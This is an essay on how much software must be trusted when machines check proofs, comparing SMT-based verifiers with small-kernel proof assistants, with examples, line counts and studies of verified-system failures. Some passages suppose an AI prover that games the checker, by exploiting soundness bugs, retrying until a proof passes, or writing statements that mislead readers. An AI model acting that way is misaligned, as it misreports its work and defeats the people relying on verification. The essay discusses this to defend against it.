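# Trusted computing base size as a criterion for trusting model-generated proofs

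## What has to be trusted when a machine checks a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. These proofs are long and dull to read, so a computer checks them. For software, most of that checking happens in verifiers or proof assistants. In a verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, the programmer annotates fairly ordinary code with what it should achieve, and an automatic prover does most of the proving. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light, a user builds a proof in a formal logic, often with a good deal of automation, and the assistant checks each step. Verifiers already have industrial users. Amazon Web Services rebuilt its authorization engine in Dafny (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified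 Compiler for Dafny*), and a research group uses Verus to verify a language model's code (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024, *Verus*).

A language model can also write the proof, and the attraction is that nobody then has to trust the model. The model may be careless, or its training may have rewarded it for getting anything past the checker, but neither matters as long as the checker accepts only valid proofs. People still have to trust the trusted computing base, which is all the software that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish the stated result. A popular rule of thumb is that a smaller base makes a proof more believable. Judging that rule requires knowing what the base contains, which differs a good deal between Dafny and Lean.

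The specification is the formal statement of what the program must do. No tool can compare it with what its author had in mind, so users of every design have to trust it. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and a soundness bug is a fault that makes it accept one. A false acceptance is any case in which a checker accepts a claim that is false or that nobody has proved. A completeness bug makes the checker reject a true claim, which wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone.

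### The absolute-value method in Dafny

Here is a small Dafny method that returns the absolute value of `x` and promises a result of at least 0:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and it is weaker than the method's name suggests. A method that always returned 0 would satisfy it, so Dafny would correctly accept that method.

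Dafny's front end parses the method and translates it into Boogie, an intermediate language built for verification. Boogie is also a verification-condition generator, a tool that produces logical formulas (verification conditions) whose validity implies that the program meets its specification. Lean (2026), the project that develops the Lean prover, describes such a generator's job as turning "code and specifications into proof obligations". The formulas then go to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic prover for formulas over integers, arrays, bit-vectors and the like. Dafny normally uses Z3. Verus starts from Rust code and uses its own intermediate languages, but it also sends its formulas to Z3. Tools that work this way are called SMT-based verifiers.

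The generator works backwards from the promise. For a statement S and a condition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition on the state before S that guarantees Q afterwards. The textbook rules are short:

```
wp(x := e, Q)            =  Q, with e in place of x
wp(assert e, Q)          =  e ∧ Q
wp(assume e, Q)          =  e ⇒ Q
wp(S; T, Q)              =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
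wp(if b then S else T, Q) =  (b ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(T, Q))
```

An `assert` adds a claim to prove, while an `assume` adds one the prover may use without proof. An `assume` is far more dangerous because after `assume false` the obligation Q becomes false ⇒ Q, which holds for any Q. Dafny offers `assume` to its users as an escape construct, a documented feature that makes the tool accept a claim without proof. Verifiers also generate assumptions internally. A method's precondition becomes an assumption at the start of its body, and the rule for `if` only adds the outcome of the test as an assumption at the start of each branch.

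Applied to the method, with y ≥ 0 as the condition to establish, the rules give:

```
wp(y := -x, y ≥ 0)  =  -x ≥ 0
wp(y := x,  y ≥ 0)  =   x ≥ 0
wp(whole body, y ≥ 0)  =  (x < 0 ⇒ -x ≥ 0) ∧ (¬(x < 0) ⇒ x ≥ 0)
```

The method has no precondition, so the last formula has to hold for every integer x. A solver is built to search for values that make a formula true, so the verifier sends it the negation:

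```
(x < 0 ∧ -x < 0)  ∨  (¬(x < 0) ∧ x < 0)
```

Any x that satisfies this formula is an input on which the method violates its specification. The part before the "or" requires x to be both negative and positive, and the part after it requires x to be both below 0 and not below 0. No integer satisfies either part, so the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and Dafny reports the method as verified. If the programmer had forgotten the minus sign, the solver would have returned "sat" with a counterexample such as x = −1. The solver can also return "unknown", which the verifier treats as a failure. This happens in practice because, as Lattuada and colleagues explain, solving formulas with quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") is undecidable in general, and solvers rely on heuristics.

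"Unsat" is harder to check than a counterexample. Anyone can put −1 into the formula and see the problem, but "unsat" is a claim about infinitely many integers. By default, the solver returns it without a proof, and the verifier accepts it without checking.

The solver can also be right about the formula while the formula is wrong about the program. Dafny's `int` is the mathematical integers, but a 32-bit integer in Rust stops at −2,147,483,648, and the negation of that number does not fit in 32 bits. A front end for Rust that modelled machine integers as unbounded would produce exactly the formula above. Z3 would correctly return "unsat", and the user would have a false acceptance that no improvement to Z3 could prevent. (Verus does check for overflow. The example only shows how much rides on the translation.)

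The generator can introduce errors of its own, because working rules are longer than textbook ones. Nezamabadi and his co-authors, who built a generator for a subset of Dafny and proved it correct, avoid plain substitution when handling assignments. Suppose a program sets b to a + a + a, then sets x to b + b + b and y to c, and must end with x < y. Substituting backwards gives b + b + b < c and then a sum of nine a's on the left, and in a long program the formula can become huge. Substitution is also easy to get wrong when several variables change at once. So Nezamabadi and colleagues keep the assignment in the formula as a local definition ("let b = a + a + a in ..."). Their rule then needs side conditions, such as that the assigned names are distinct and already declared. They added most of these conditions when the soundness proof turned out to need them.

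Loops are harder to handle. The programmer supplies an invariant, and the generator must emit conditions that the invariant holds on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the desired result once the loop test fails. The generator must also ensure that some quantity decreases on each pass, so that the loop ends, and identify which variables the loop may have changed. If it missed one, the prover would keep using a fact about that variable's old value and could prove something false.

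### The same claim in Lean

In Lean one can write the function and the promise like this:

```
def myAbs (x : Int) : Int := if x < 0 then -x else x

theorem myAbs_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ myAbs x := by
  unfold myAbs
  split <;> omega
```

The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that search for a proof. Here `unfold` replaces `myAbs` with its definition, `split` separates the two branches, and `omega`, a procedure for linear arithmetic over the integers, proves each one. These commands are not passed to the kernel, the only part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is accepted. The kernel receives a declaration with a name, a statement and a finished proof term, all in a very small language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which presents a second checker for Lean, describes the underlying theory with six forms of expression: variables, universes (the types of types), references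 to earlier constants, function application, functions, and "for all" types. The kernel's actual expression language adds some other forms, such as literals for numbers and strings.

Without the bookkeeping that real tactics add, the proof term for the theorem looks roughly like this:

```
fun (x : Int) =>
  by_cases (x < 0)
    (fun (h : x < 0)    => p₁)     -- p₁ proves 0 ≤ -x
    (fun (h : ¬(x < 0)) => p₂)     -- p₂ proves 0 ≤ x
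```

`by_cases` stands in for a library lemma that the kernel checked earlier: if a property holds of a when c is true, and of b when c is false, then it holds of "if c then a else b". `omega` built the terms p₁ and p₂.

Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, so checking a proof means checking types. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel, the kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new, that its statement is a type, and that the statement contains no loose variables. It then works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

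For a function that takes an x of type A, the kernel checks that A is a type, adds x to the context, infers a type B for the body and concludes "for all x in A, B". For an application, the rule in the later published text of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* requires the argument to have the type the function expects, and the result has the function's output type with the argument filled in. In the example, the inferred type is "for all x, 0 ≤ (if x < 0 then −x else x)". The stated theorem has `myAbs x` in place of the `if` expression. The kernel unfolds the definition of `myAbs`, finds that the two types agree (Lean's term for this is definitional equality), and accepts the proof.

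The kernel does not rely on a solver's verdict. If a bug in `omega` had produced a p₁ that proved something else, the types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that tactics "do not need to be trusted at all". This applies even to sophisticated tactics like the newer `grind`, which borrows its design from SMT solvers and has cooperating engines for equalities, arithmetic and case analysis. According to Lean's own description, `grind` outputs an ordinary proof term that the kernel can check.

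Two qualifications concern the statement being proved. First, the elaborator, a large component outside the kernel, has to turn the text `0 ≤ myAbs x` into the expression that the kernel checks, and an error there could leave the user with a correct proof of some other theorem. Second, `myAbs` is a Lean function. If the program of interest is in Rust, a tool such as Aeneas has to translate it into Lean. Unless someone has proved that translation faithful, the translator belongs to the trusted base, as Dafny's front end does. A kernel removes proof search from the trusted base, and also removes the verification condition generator if it runs as a tactic inside the prover, as Lean's `mvcgen` does, but a kernel does not by itself remove the translator.

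### Protected theorems and stored proofs

A kernel is no use if other code can get round it. There are two classic ways to prevent that.

Robin Milner's design, from the LCF prover of the 1970s, relies on the type system of the language the prover is written in. Theorems have their own type, and only the kernel's functions can produce values of that type. Each function implements one rule of inference. For example, the function for modus ponens takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B"; given anything else, it fails. Users can program whatever proof search they like on top, but their code can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions. The prover keeps the theorem but not the steps of its proof, unless someone has modified it to record them. Discarding the steps saves a lot of space. Flyspeck, the project that formalized a proof of Kepler's conjecture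 on sphere packing, needed about 1.3 billion primitive steps in HOL Light for its main text, by the count in Adams, *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016).

In the other approach, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, proof search writes out a complete proof as data, and a simple program checks it. A proof recorded in enough detail for a separate program to check is called a proof certificate. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of the documentation for a small teaching prover in Python, explains that anyone can construct a node labelled "implication introduction", but doing so proves nothing until the checker has matched the node, and everything beneath it, against the formula to be proved.

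HOL Light and Isabelle are LCF-style provers in the strict sense. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) store proof terms and check them, so they follow the de Bruijn approach. The literature classifies these systems inconsistently. Adams uses "LCF-style" loosely, for any prover that passes every proof through a kernel, and so lists Coq among the LCF systems, whereas Peano Lab puts Coq and Lean under proof terms.

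Relying on a protected theorem type means also trusting the language that protects it. HOL Light uses OCaml, and the versions that Adams examined did not guard against OCaml features that let a script change text in place or override a value's type, so a script could obtain a theorem without proving it. Isabelle's language, Standard ML, has neither feature. A stored proof, by contrast, can be exported from the process that ran untrusted code and read by a separate program, perhaps a checker that someone else wrote for the same logic. Using proof terms does not guarantee this separation. Lean's tactics ordinarily run alongside its kernel, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* advises users who worry about misuse of Lean's programming features to export their proofs and check the file.

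### What is in the base, and how big it is

| Component | Dafny, Verus | Lean, Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Trusted | Trusted |
| Parser and translator | Trusted (into Boogie, or into Verus's intermediate languages) | Trusted for the meaning of the statement, unless the user reads back what the kernel holds; trusted for the program too if it comes from another language |
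| Condition generator | Trusted | Untrusted if it runs as a tactic |
| Solver or other proof search | Trusted (Z3) | Untrusted |
| Kernel | None | Trusted, along with its logic and any added axioms |
| Proof export | None by default | In Lean, an untrusted exporter; the checker that reads the file replaces the kernel |
| Compiler for the verified program | Trusted | Trusted only for claims about the running program |
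| Operating system, hardware | Trusted | Trusted |

Lattuada and colleagues, who developed Verus, give much the same list of what its results depend on: the top-level specifications, the verifier, the solvers and the Rust compiler. Verus users rely on the compiler twice. Its type checker enforces Rust's ownership rules, which spare Verus most explicit reasoning about memory, and the compiler then produces the executable. In Lean, the compiler has to be trusted only when someone runs a compiled program and expects a theorem about it to apply, or when a proof uses native evaluation, which runs part of the check as compiled machine code.

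Published sizes exist mainly for the provers:

| System | Code counted | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | Logical core | 900 | Adams |
| HOL Light | Core system, with parser and printer | 2,300 | Adams |
| Isabelle2014 | Core system | About 18,000 | Adams |
| Coq 8.4 | Logical core | 11,500 OCaml and 1,600 C | Adams |
| Coq 8.4 | Core system | 45,000 OCaml and 1,600 C | Adams |
| Peano Lab | Checker | 234 | Peano Lab |

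The figures for Lean are rougher. In *Trusted codebase size*, a forum thread started by Dvořák (2025), Floris van Doorn guessed that the kernel has about 20,000 lines of code and that two external checkers have 6,000 to 8,000 each, including the pretty printer. He marked the kernel figure with a question mark and said he did not think Lean's developers had aimed for the smallest possible kernel or precisely defined its boundary. Descriptions of Dafny, Boogie, Verus and Z3 list components but give no line counts. Nezamabadi and colleagues, for example, call Dafny's compiler and verification pipeline "substantial pieces of software". The available line counts can rank provers only roughly, because the counting methods differ. Adams left out blank lines, comments and module interfaces, while Peano Lab counts physical lines. Adams also could not say exactly where Isabelle's core ends.

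Even a careful line count would miss a lot that matters for trust. Coq's logical core is about fifteen times the size of HOL Light's, but the difference in what the code does probably matters more. Coq's core has to establish that recursive functions terminate and keep its universes consistent, while HOL Light implements one of the simplest logics in use. Adams worried that very few people fully understand Coq's core. The count also leaves out whatever the code runs on or calls. The host language of the prover with 900 lines, for example, let scripts bypass the kernel. Lean's kernel hands arithmetic on large numbers to a native implementation, so an external checker for Lean will probably depend on a big-number library that is unlikely to be included in its line count.

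The display of theorems is another omission. A user learns what a prover has proved by reading its output, and both Adams and *Type Checking in Lean 4* draw on work by Freek Wiedijk about valid theorems that print as something else. This matters more when the author, human or model, gains by having a reader misunderstand the statement. The kernel would not catch the problem, because the theorem it checked is valid.

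Lines also differ in the harm they can do. Before calling Z3, Verus prunes definitions that the current module cannot reach and picks the patterns that determine when the solver applies a "for all" fact. If Verus prunes too much or picks bad patterns, the solver has fewer facts to work with and may fail to prove a true claim, which is a completeness bug. A line that adds a false axiom to the query or fails to emit an obligation is a soundness bug, but a line count gives both kinds the same weight.

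## The case for accepting only what a small kernel has checked

Leonardo de Moura started both Lean and Z3, the solver behind Dafny and Verus. In March 2026 he argued that checking a proof is easy even though finding one is hard, so nobody has to trust the software that finds proofs. He contrasted this approach with Dafny, Verus and F* (another language that relies on Z3 for its proofs), which in his view add their own bugs to Z3's.

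De Moura (2026) gives an example with a language model as the prover in *Lean*, a set of slides from the same month. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. Lean uses one language for code and proofs, so there is no translator to trust between the Lean program and the theorem about it. But the proof is about the Lean version, and according to the slides, only the test suite connects that version to the C original.

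Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. The prover, whether a person, a tactic or a language model, may be incompetent or dishonest.
2. The checker alone decides which proofs to accept, and the prover can influence it only by handing it a proof.
3. Checking a finished proof takes little time and little code.
4. People can read a short checker, test it and write a second one, and this leaves it with very few soundness bugs.

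Conclusion: if a proof passes such a checker, that is strong evidence for the formula it claims to prove, whoever wrote it.

The assumption that the prover may be dishonest allows for the worst case, so no evidence about language models could undermine it. Giving the checker sole authority to accept proofs is a design choice, but whether a particular proof assistant achieves this is a factual question. HOL Light scripts, for example, could bypass the kernel through OCaml. The claims about required resources and short checkers are empirical, and some of the best early evidence on them comes from security research on running programs written by strangers.

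### Programs that carry their own proofs

Someone who receives a proof from a model is much like someone who runs a downloaded program, in that neither has reason to trust the author. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee proposed that an operating system publish a safety policy and that each program come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The system checks the proof before running the program, and needs no cryptography or third party to vouch for the author. They called this proof-carrying code, which is also the title of Necula's 1997 paper on the idea.

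Proof-carrying code removed proof search from the trusted base, so the code's author could use any solver. The formula to be proved still came from a verification-condition generator, which the author and the recipient each ran on the program. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, reported that this generator took 23,000 lines of C in Cedilla Systems' implementation. It had to interpret the machine instructions, carry out substitutions and derive preconditions and postconditions from declarations. If a bug made it produce the wrong formula, the author would prove that formula and the recipient would check the proof. Dafny's users run the same risk with Boogie and, unlike users of proof-carrying code, they also accept the solver's verdict without a proof.

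The early systems also built typing rules into the checker. For example, if x is the address of a pair, then the value at x has the pair's first type and the value at x + 1 has its second. The designers had proved such rules sound by hand, sometimes only for simplified versions of their systems.

Appel's foundational version removes both the generator and the built-in typing rules. The recipient instead trusts a description of the processor, written in higher-order logic. A machine state consists of a register bank r and a memory m, and each instruction is a relation between the state before it (r, m) and the state after it (r′, m′). The instruction that loads register i from the address in register j plus an offset c looks like this:

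```
load(i, j, c):
    r'(i) = m(r(j) + c)          register i receives the value
  ∧ readable(r(j) + c)           the policy allows reading this address
  ∧ r'(x) = r(x) for all x ≠ i   other registers keep their values
  ∧ m' = m                       memory does not change
```

A real processor would carry out a load from a forbidden address. In the model the `readable` condition fails, so the state has no successor. The same happens at an illegal instruction. Safety can then be defined very briefly:

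```
safe-state(r, m)  =  every state reachable from (r, m) has a successor
```

A program is safe if it starts in a safe state no matter where it sits in memory or what the other registers contain. The program appears in the theorem as the list of integers that the processor will execute, so the recipient does not need to trust the compiler or assembler that produced them.

These definitions now contain the information about the instructions that was previously built into the generator. The generator's rules for reasoning about programs, and the rules about types, become lemmas that the author has to prove and the checker has to check. This makes the author's job much harder. Appel's first model of types, for example, could not handle record fields that a program changes after creating them. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues instead kept a generator and proved it sound in Isabelle (*Prototyping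 Proof Carrying Code*).

If the processor description omits an instruction, no program that uses that instruction can be proved safe. This is a completeness problem and does little harm, whereas a wrong description of an instruction could cause the checker to accept an unsafe program.

### Counting the lines that were left

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest useful checker for a real application, and then counted everything a user had to trust, apart from the hardware and two calls to the operating system:

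| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Encoding of Sparc processor instructions | 460 |
| Behaviour of those instructions | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser, in C | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms, in C | 167 |
| Rest of the checker, in C | 208 |
| Total | 2,668 |

They compared this with 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, a Java system that used conventional proof-carrying code, and with 50,000 to 200,000 for various Java virtual machines. They called line counts a "crude" measure but preferred it to none. To show why size matters, they cited a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have about twelve such bugs and their own system about one. The finding supports keeping checkers small in general, but it is a poor way to estimate the bugs in any particular checker,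 because there is little reason to expect a rate measured in browsers to hold for a short program written to be read.

The design decisions are more informative than the total line count. The group wrote its proofs in Twelf, a tool that fills in types the user has left out. Trusting that feature would have added about 5,000 lines in the language ML to the trusted code. Having Twelf print the completed definitions would have avoided this but lengthened them from 1,700 lines to 11,000. The group instead rewrote the definitions by hand with the types included, which added 124 lines.

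Elsewhere, Appel and colleagues added code to the checker to minimise what a person has to read and understand. The parser makes up more than half of the C code. A checker can work without one, but then a person would have had to inspect 22,270 entries in a graph to know what the axioms and definitions were. Another 55 lines of built-in arithmetic replaced what would have been millions of lines of axioms.

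"A Trustworthy Proof Checker" also considers the risk from the compiler. A C compiler might have a bug, or its author might have planted code in it that sabotages the checker. The compiled checker has about 3,900 machine instructions, which the paper argues is few enough for a determined person to compare with the source. The checker was written in C rather than ML partly because ML's runtime system and garbage collector would also have needed inspection.

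Their checker type-checked a sample proof of 287,285 lines in 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III, while Twelf took 43.8 seconds. The sample was a large set of lemmas for use in later proofs about real programs, so the result does not show how long a complete safety proof would take to check. Checking took more than ten times as long before the group optimised the checker to skip searching for variables in terms that had none.

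Checking can be infeasible even when the proof is valid. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) gives an example using the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could evaluate ack(100). A proof that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by computing both sides is therefore infeasible to check, while the general fact that n − n = 0 gives the result immediately. In type theories related to those of Lean and Rocq, comparing two types can require this kind of computation. The proof's author can sometimes help by recording the steps of the comparison, but the record may itself be too large. Checking is therefore easy for proofs written to be easy to check, but not for all valid proofs.

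### Reading the checker instead of the proof

Pollack held that people come to believe a proof by understanding something for themselves. Nobody can understand a formal proof that runs to millions of steps, so he proposed that people instead read a simple checker that does no searching and only confirms that each step follows from a stated rule. Someone who understands the checker has an indirect reason to believe every proof it accepts.

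Relying on a checker instead of reading the proofs works only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack repeated a remark by J Moore, who helped write the prover NQTHM. For years, Moore said, the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them. That changed only with a formal proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

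HOL Light meets the condition easily. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* put its kernel at fewer than 500 lines, few enough to check by hand, and even Adams's higher count for its logical core was 900. Lean is a harder case. If van Doorn's rough guess of 20,000 lines is right, its kernel is almost as long as the 23,000-line generator that Appel wanted to get rid of. The comparison is loose, because the two programs do different jobs in different languages. Still, few Lean users can have read its kernel in the way Pollack had in mind, so the case for Lean has to rest more on testing and second implementations. De Moura's slides reflect this by mentioning the small kernel together with the ability to export proofs for independent checking.

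Pollack also used independent checking to answer an older objection. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process of reading, discussing and reusing it, and that a machine-checked proof has to be believed blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed about the social process but thought it could apply to checkers. Experts could referee a few simple checkers for widely used logics, and anyone could run a doubtful proof through several of them. He rejected a proposal to attach a cryptographic certificate that some tool had accepted a theorem, because the recipient needs the proof itself to check it independently. By that standard, an "unsat" result from Z3 without a proof is not enough either.

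Pollack considered it unlikely that a bug in the compiler or hardware would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. Appel and colleagues objected that this assumes errors are accidental. An attacker can study the checker and the compiler, find a bug, and construct a proof that triggers it. They had found only completeness bugs in several years of using Twelf, but noted that nobody on the project had tested it as an attacker would. A good record with honest users is weaker evidence when the prover is a model trained with rewards for getting its proofs accepted. The objection matters in practice because kernels do occasionally have soundness bugs.

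### Which theorem the kernel has accepted

Pollack separated the question of whether a formula is a theorem from the question of which theorem it is. A machine can answer the first question, but the second depends on what somebody had in mind, so a person has to read the formula, every definition it uses, directly or indirectly, and any assumptions the proof used. They don't need to read the lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof.

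The part that people must check can still be long. In the system that Appel and colleagues built, the logic, the processor description and the definition of safety take up 1,865 of the 2,668 trusted lines, or 70 percent. A second checker would not catch a mistake in those lines, because it would start from the same definitions. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) draws the same boundary for proofs written by AI agents: the verifier should check the answer and the human should check the question.

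Reading the formula correctly also requires an accurate display. Suppose a formula contains two variables of different types, both called x, and the program that prints it leaves out the types. The two variables look like one on the screen, so a true statement can appear false.

Pollack complained that discussions of LCF-style provers often overlooked this risk, and Freek Wiedijk later named a test after him. As Kubota summarised it on a mailing list for prover users, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it has printed. Kubota notes that Wiedijk took the part of a malicious user when he examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other provers. The missing safeguard was a check that the printed text, when read back in, gives the original formula. But a system that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" back as "true" would pass this check, so Kubota wanted provers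 to also meet a condition proposed by Adams, that the display be faithful to the formula.

In proof-carrying code, the recipient supplies the logic, the definitions and the safety policy, and the untrusted author supplies only the program and the proof. The recipient therefore never has to work out from the author's output what the theorem says. A user who writes the Lean statement and its definitions and asks a model only for the proof gets much the same protection. If the model also writes the definitions and the statement, the user has to read all of them as untrusted, because a kernel of any size can't check whether they express what the user meant.

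## The case for SMT-based verifiers despite their larger trusted base

A proof kernel doesn't check everything that users must trust, including all the code that the theorem doesn't cover. If the extra software that Dafny and Verus rely on seldom causes verified systems to fail, shrinking it gains little, and engineers may do better to verify more code and test their specifications.

### Where verified systems have failed

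Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reported on more than eight months of looking for bugs in three research prototypes. Each keeps data consistent across several servers despite crashes and network faults. IronFleet's developers used Dafny, while those of Verdi and Chapar used Coq. The group read code and specifications, subjected the servers to duplicated packets and failing disk operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 faults:

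| Location of the fault | IronFleet (Dafny) | Verdi (Coq) | Chapar (Coq) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The interface code connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's interface code assumed, for example, that one read from the network would return a whole request, and the server crashed when it got part of one. It also discarded the old snapshot of its data before the new one was safely on disk. Coq's kernel could not have caught either fault, because the proofs assumed the interface code was correct. The proof also did not cover memory use, and Verdi crashed when code generated from the verified part ran out of stack memory.

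IronFleet had no interface faults, and Fonseca and colleagues note that it also had the fewest unverified components. This suggests an argument for automation, because if a solver reduces the work of proving, a team can verify more of the system and leave less code where such bugs can occur. Three systems are too few to establish that, though.

Two of the three tool faults that seem to count against Dafny arose because a tool did not check whether the solver had finished normally. Neither involved the solver's reasoning or the formulas it received. In the first, IronFleet's build tool stopped reading Dafny's output too early and missed the message that Z3 had crashed, so while Z3 was crashing it reported any program as verified, even one that asserted `false`. Z3 crashed because of a separate fault in the IronFleet package, which combined a 64-bit Z3 with 32-bit libraries. In the other, Boogie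 did not handle the exception that arose when a user interrupted the solver, and Dafny then reported the files as verified. A proof assistant has some protection here, since a crashed prover leaves no proof for the kernel to accept, but a build script could misread a proof assistant's output too.

Most of the faulty interface components had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of a trusted base that includes an operating system and a verifier. The group looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, it counted 12 protocol bugs. The group warns against comparing these totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

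Their explanation for the clean protocols is probably the best argument for tolerating an imperfect checker. Verified code fails only if its author makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or verifier hides that mistake. If 1 function in 10 contained a mistake and the verifier missed 1 mistake in 10,000 (both numbers are invented), only 1 function in 100,000 would be wrong and accepted.

People wrote the proofs in all three systems, and they weren't looking for verifier bugs that would let their mistakes pass, as a model might. Fonseca and colleagues remark that the correctness of verification tools matters more if the programmer is an adversary. Their study also excluded the verifier's core, so it can show that faults in specifications and interfaces are common, but not that solver faults are rare.

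HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux and verified with F* and Z3, has a longer record. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of its use. The library has 245,000 lines of verified F* code and 1,800 lines of unverified C support code. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code, for instance on platforms the project hadn't tested. Large verified components stayed free of known bugs. If a fault in Z3 had let a serious coding error through in those components, someone might have noticed it.

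Bhargavan helped build HACL*, but a critic found much the same pattern. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two newer cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in specification and proof code. Kobeissi places none of the 13 in the solver.

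### Specifications that accept wrong programs

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did discard duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and Dafny still accepted the program. If a client sent a request again after a lost reply, the modified server could carry it out twice. The developers already knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the promised consistency property differently, but they added a comment to the code. In Chapar, a client program asserted a condition that the surrounding `if` had already established, so the assertion could never fail.

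*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) looks for weak specifications on a larger scale. The tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, and runs Dafny again with the same specification. If Dafny rejects the changed program, the specification has detected the change. If Dafny accepts it, either the specification is too weak or the change did not affect the program's behavior.

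One of their examples is a method that should return the elements common to two arrays, a and b. Its specification had an implication where it needed an equivalence:

```
weak:    x ∈ result  ⇒  (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
strong:  x ∈ result  ⇔  (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
```

An empty result satisfies the weak version for any a and b, since it contains no x to check. Dafny still accepted the method when the tool deleted the code that adds elements to the result. The repair also needed a stronger loop invariant, because Dafny could not have proved the new direction without it.

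The tool produced 112,810 changed versions of 794 programs, and on average a program's specification detected 79 percent of the changes that gave a clear result. The remaining 21 percent overstates how common weak specifications are. Amaral and her co-authors inspected all 284 undetected changes that affected methods with postconditions in 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 157 made no difference to the program's behaviour, 50 remained unclear, and 77 came from five weak specifications, or one per 241 lines of code.

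That rate shouldn't be applied to industrial software, because most of the 794 programs came from a benchmark and the five weak specifications came from two projects. Notably, though, language models had written four of the five programs for an earlier study. The method can also miss errors, since changing the program may not reveal a misunderstanding that the program and specification share.

Translating any of these specifications into Lean would preserve the mistake, and Lean's kernel would accept a correct proof of it. The argument for concentrating on specifications can be put as a bound. A verified program disappoints its user if the specification is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the checker accepts a false claim, so

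```
P(failure)  ≤  P(wrong specification) + P(wrong translation) + P(false acceptance)
```

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 percent of specifications are wrong and that the checker wrongly accepts 0.01 percent of programs. A perfect checker would then lower the bound by only 0.01 percentage points, while halving the specification errors would lower it by 2.5 points.

Advocates of small kernels reply that the two risks add. A wrong specification doesn't make a checker bug harmless, and once a team has improved its specification, the checker accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. People can also read a specification and fix it, but nobody can read a solver run that ends in "unsat" and confirm that it was right. A false acceptance is more serious too. The method with the weak specification still never returns an element that is missing from one of the arrays, but after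 a false acceptance, the user can't rely on any part of the specification.

I find the reply persuasive for a dishonest prover but much less so for an honest one, where 0.01 percent may be the right order of magnitude.

 That figure is a guess, however, and a model that keeps trying until something passes could push it up.

### What a Rust-to-Lean pipeline still trusts

A kernel has less to offer when the program isn't written in the prover's own language. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a project that verifies cryptographic Rust code in Lean. Its tools translate the Rust code into Lean functions, and engineers state what those functions should do. Engineers and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, then write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, and on that basis the paper concludes that AI output cannot compromise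 soundness. That holds for the proofs, but the result also depends on several things outside the kernel:

| Trusted part | Role | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Charon and Aeneas, or Hax | Translate Rust into Lean | The Lean function behaves differently from the Rust one |
| Rust's borrow checker | Gives guarantees about memory that Aeneas relies on | The Lean function omits an interaction through memory |
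| Rewritten models | Replace production code that the tools cannot translate | The model and the production code differ |
| Specifications and preconditions | State the result and when it applies | The theorem is too weak, or callers break its conditions |
| Axioms about external interfaces | Describe code that the tools cannot see | A false axiom makes false theorems provable |

The rewritten models are easy to overlook. Aeneas could not translate a generic function from Plonky3, a toolkit for building cryptographic proof systems, so the engineers wrote a simpler version that handles only 64-bit integers. They proved that this version matches the definition in a mathematical library. They state that it is equivalent to the production code but describe no proof. The theorem also assumes that every input is below a prime p and that p² fits in 64 bits, so production callers have to meet both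 conditions.

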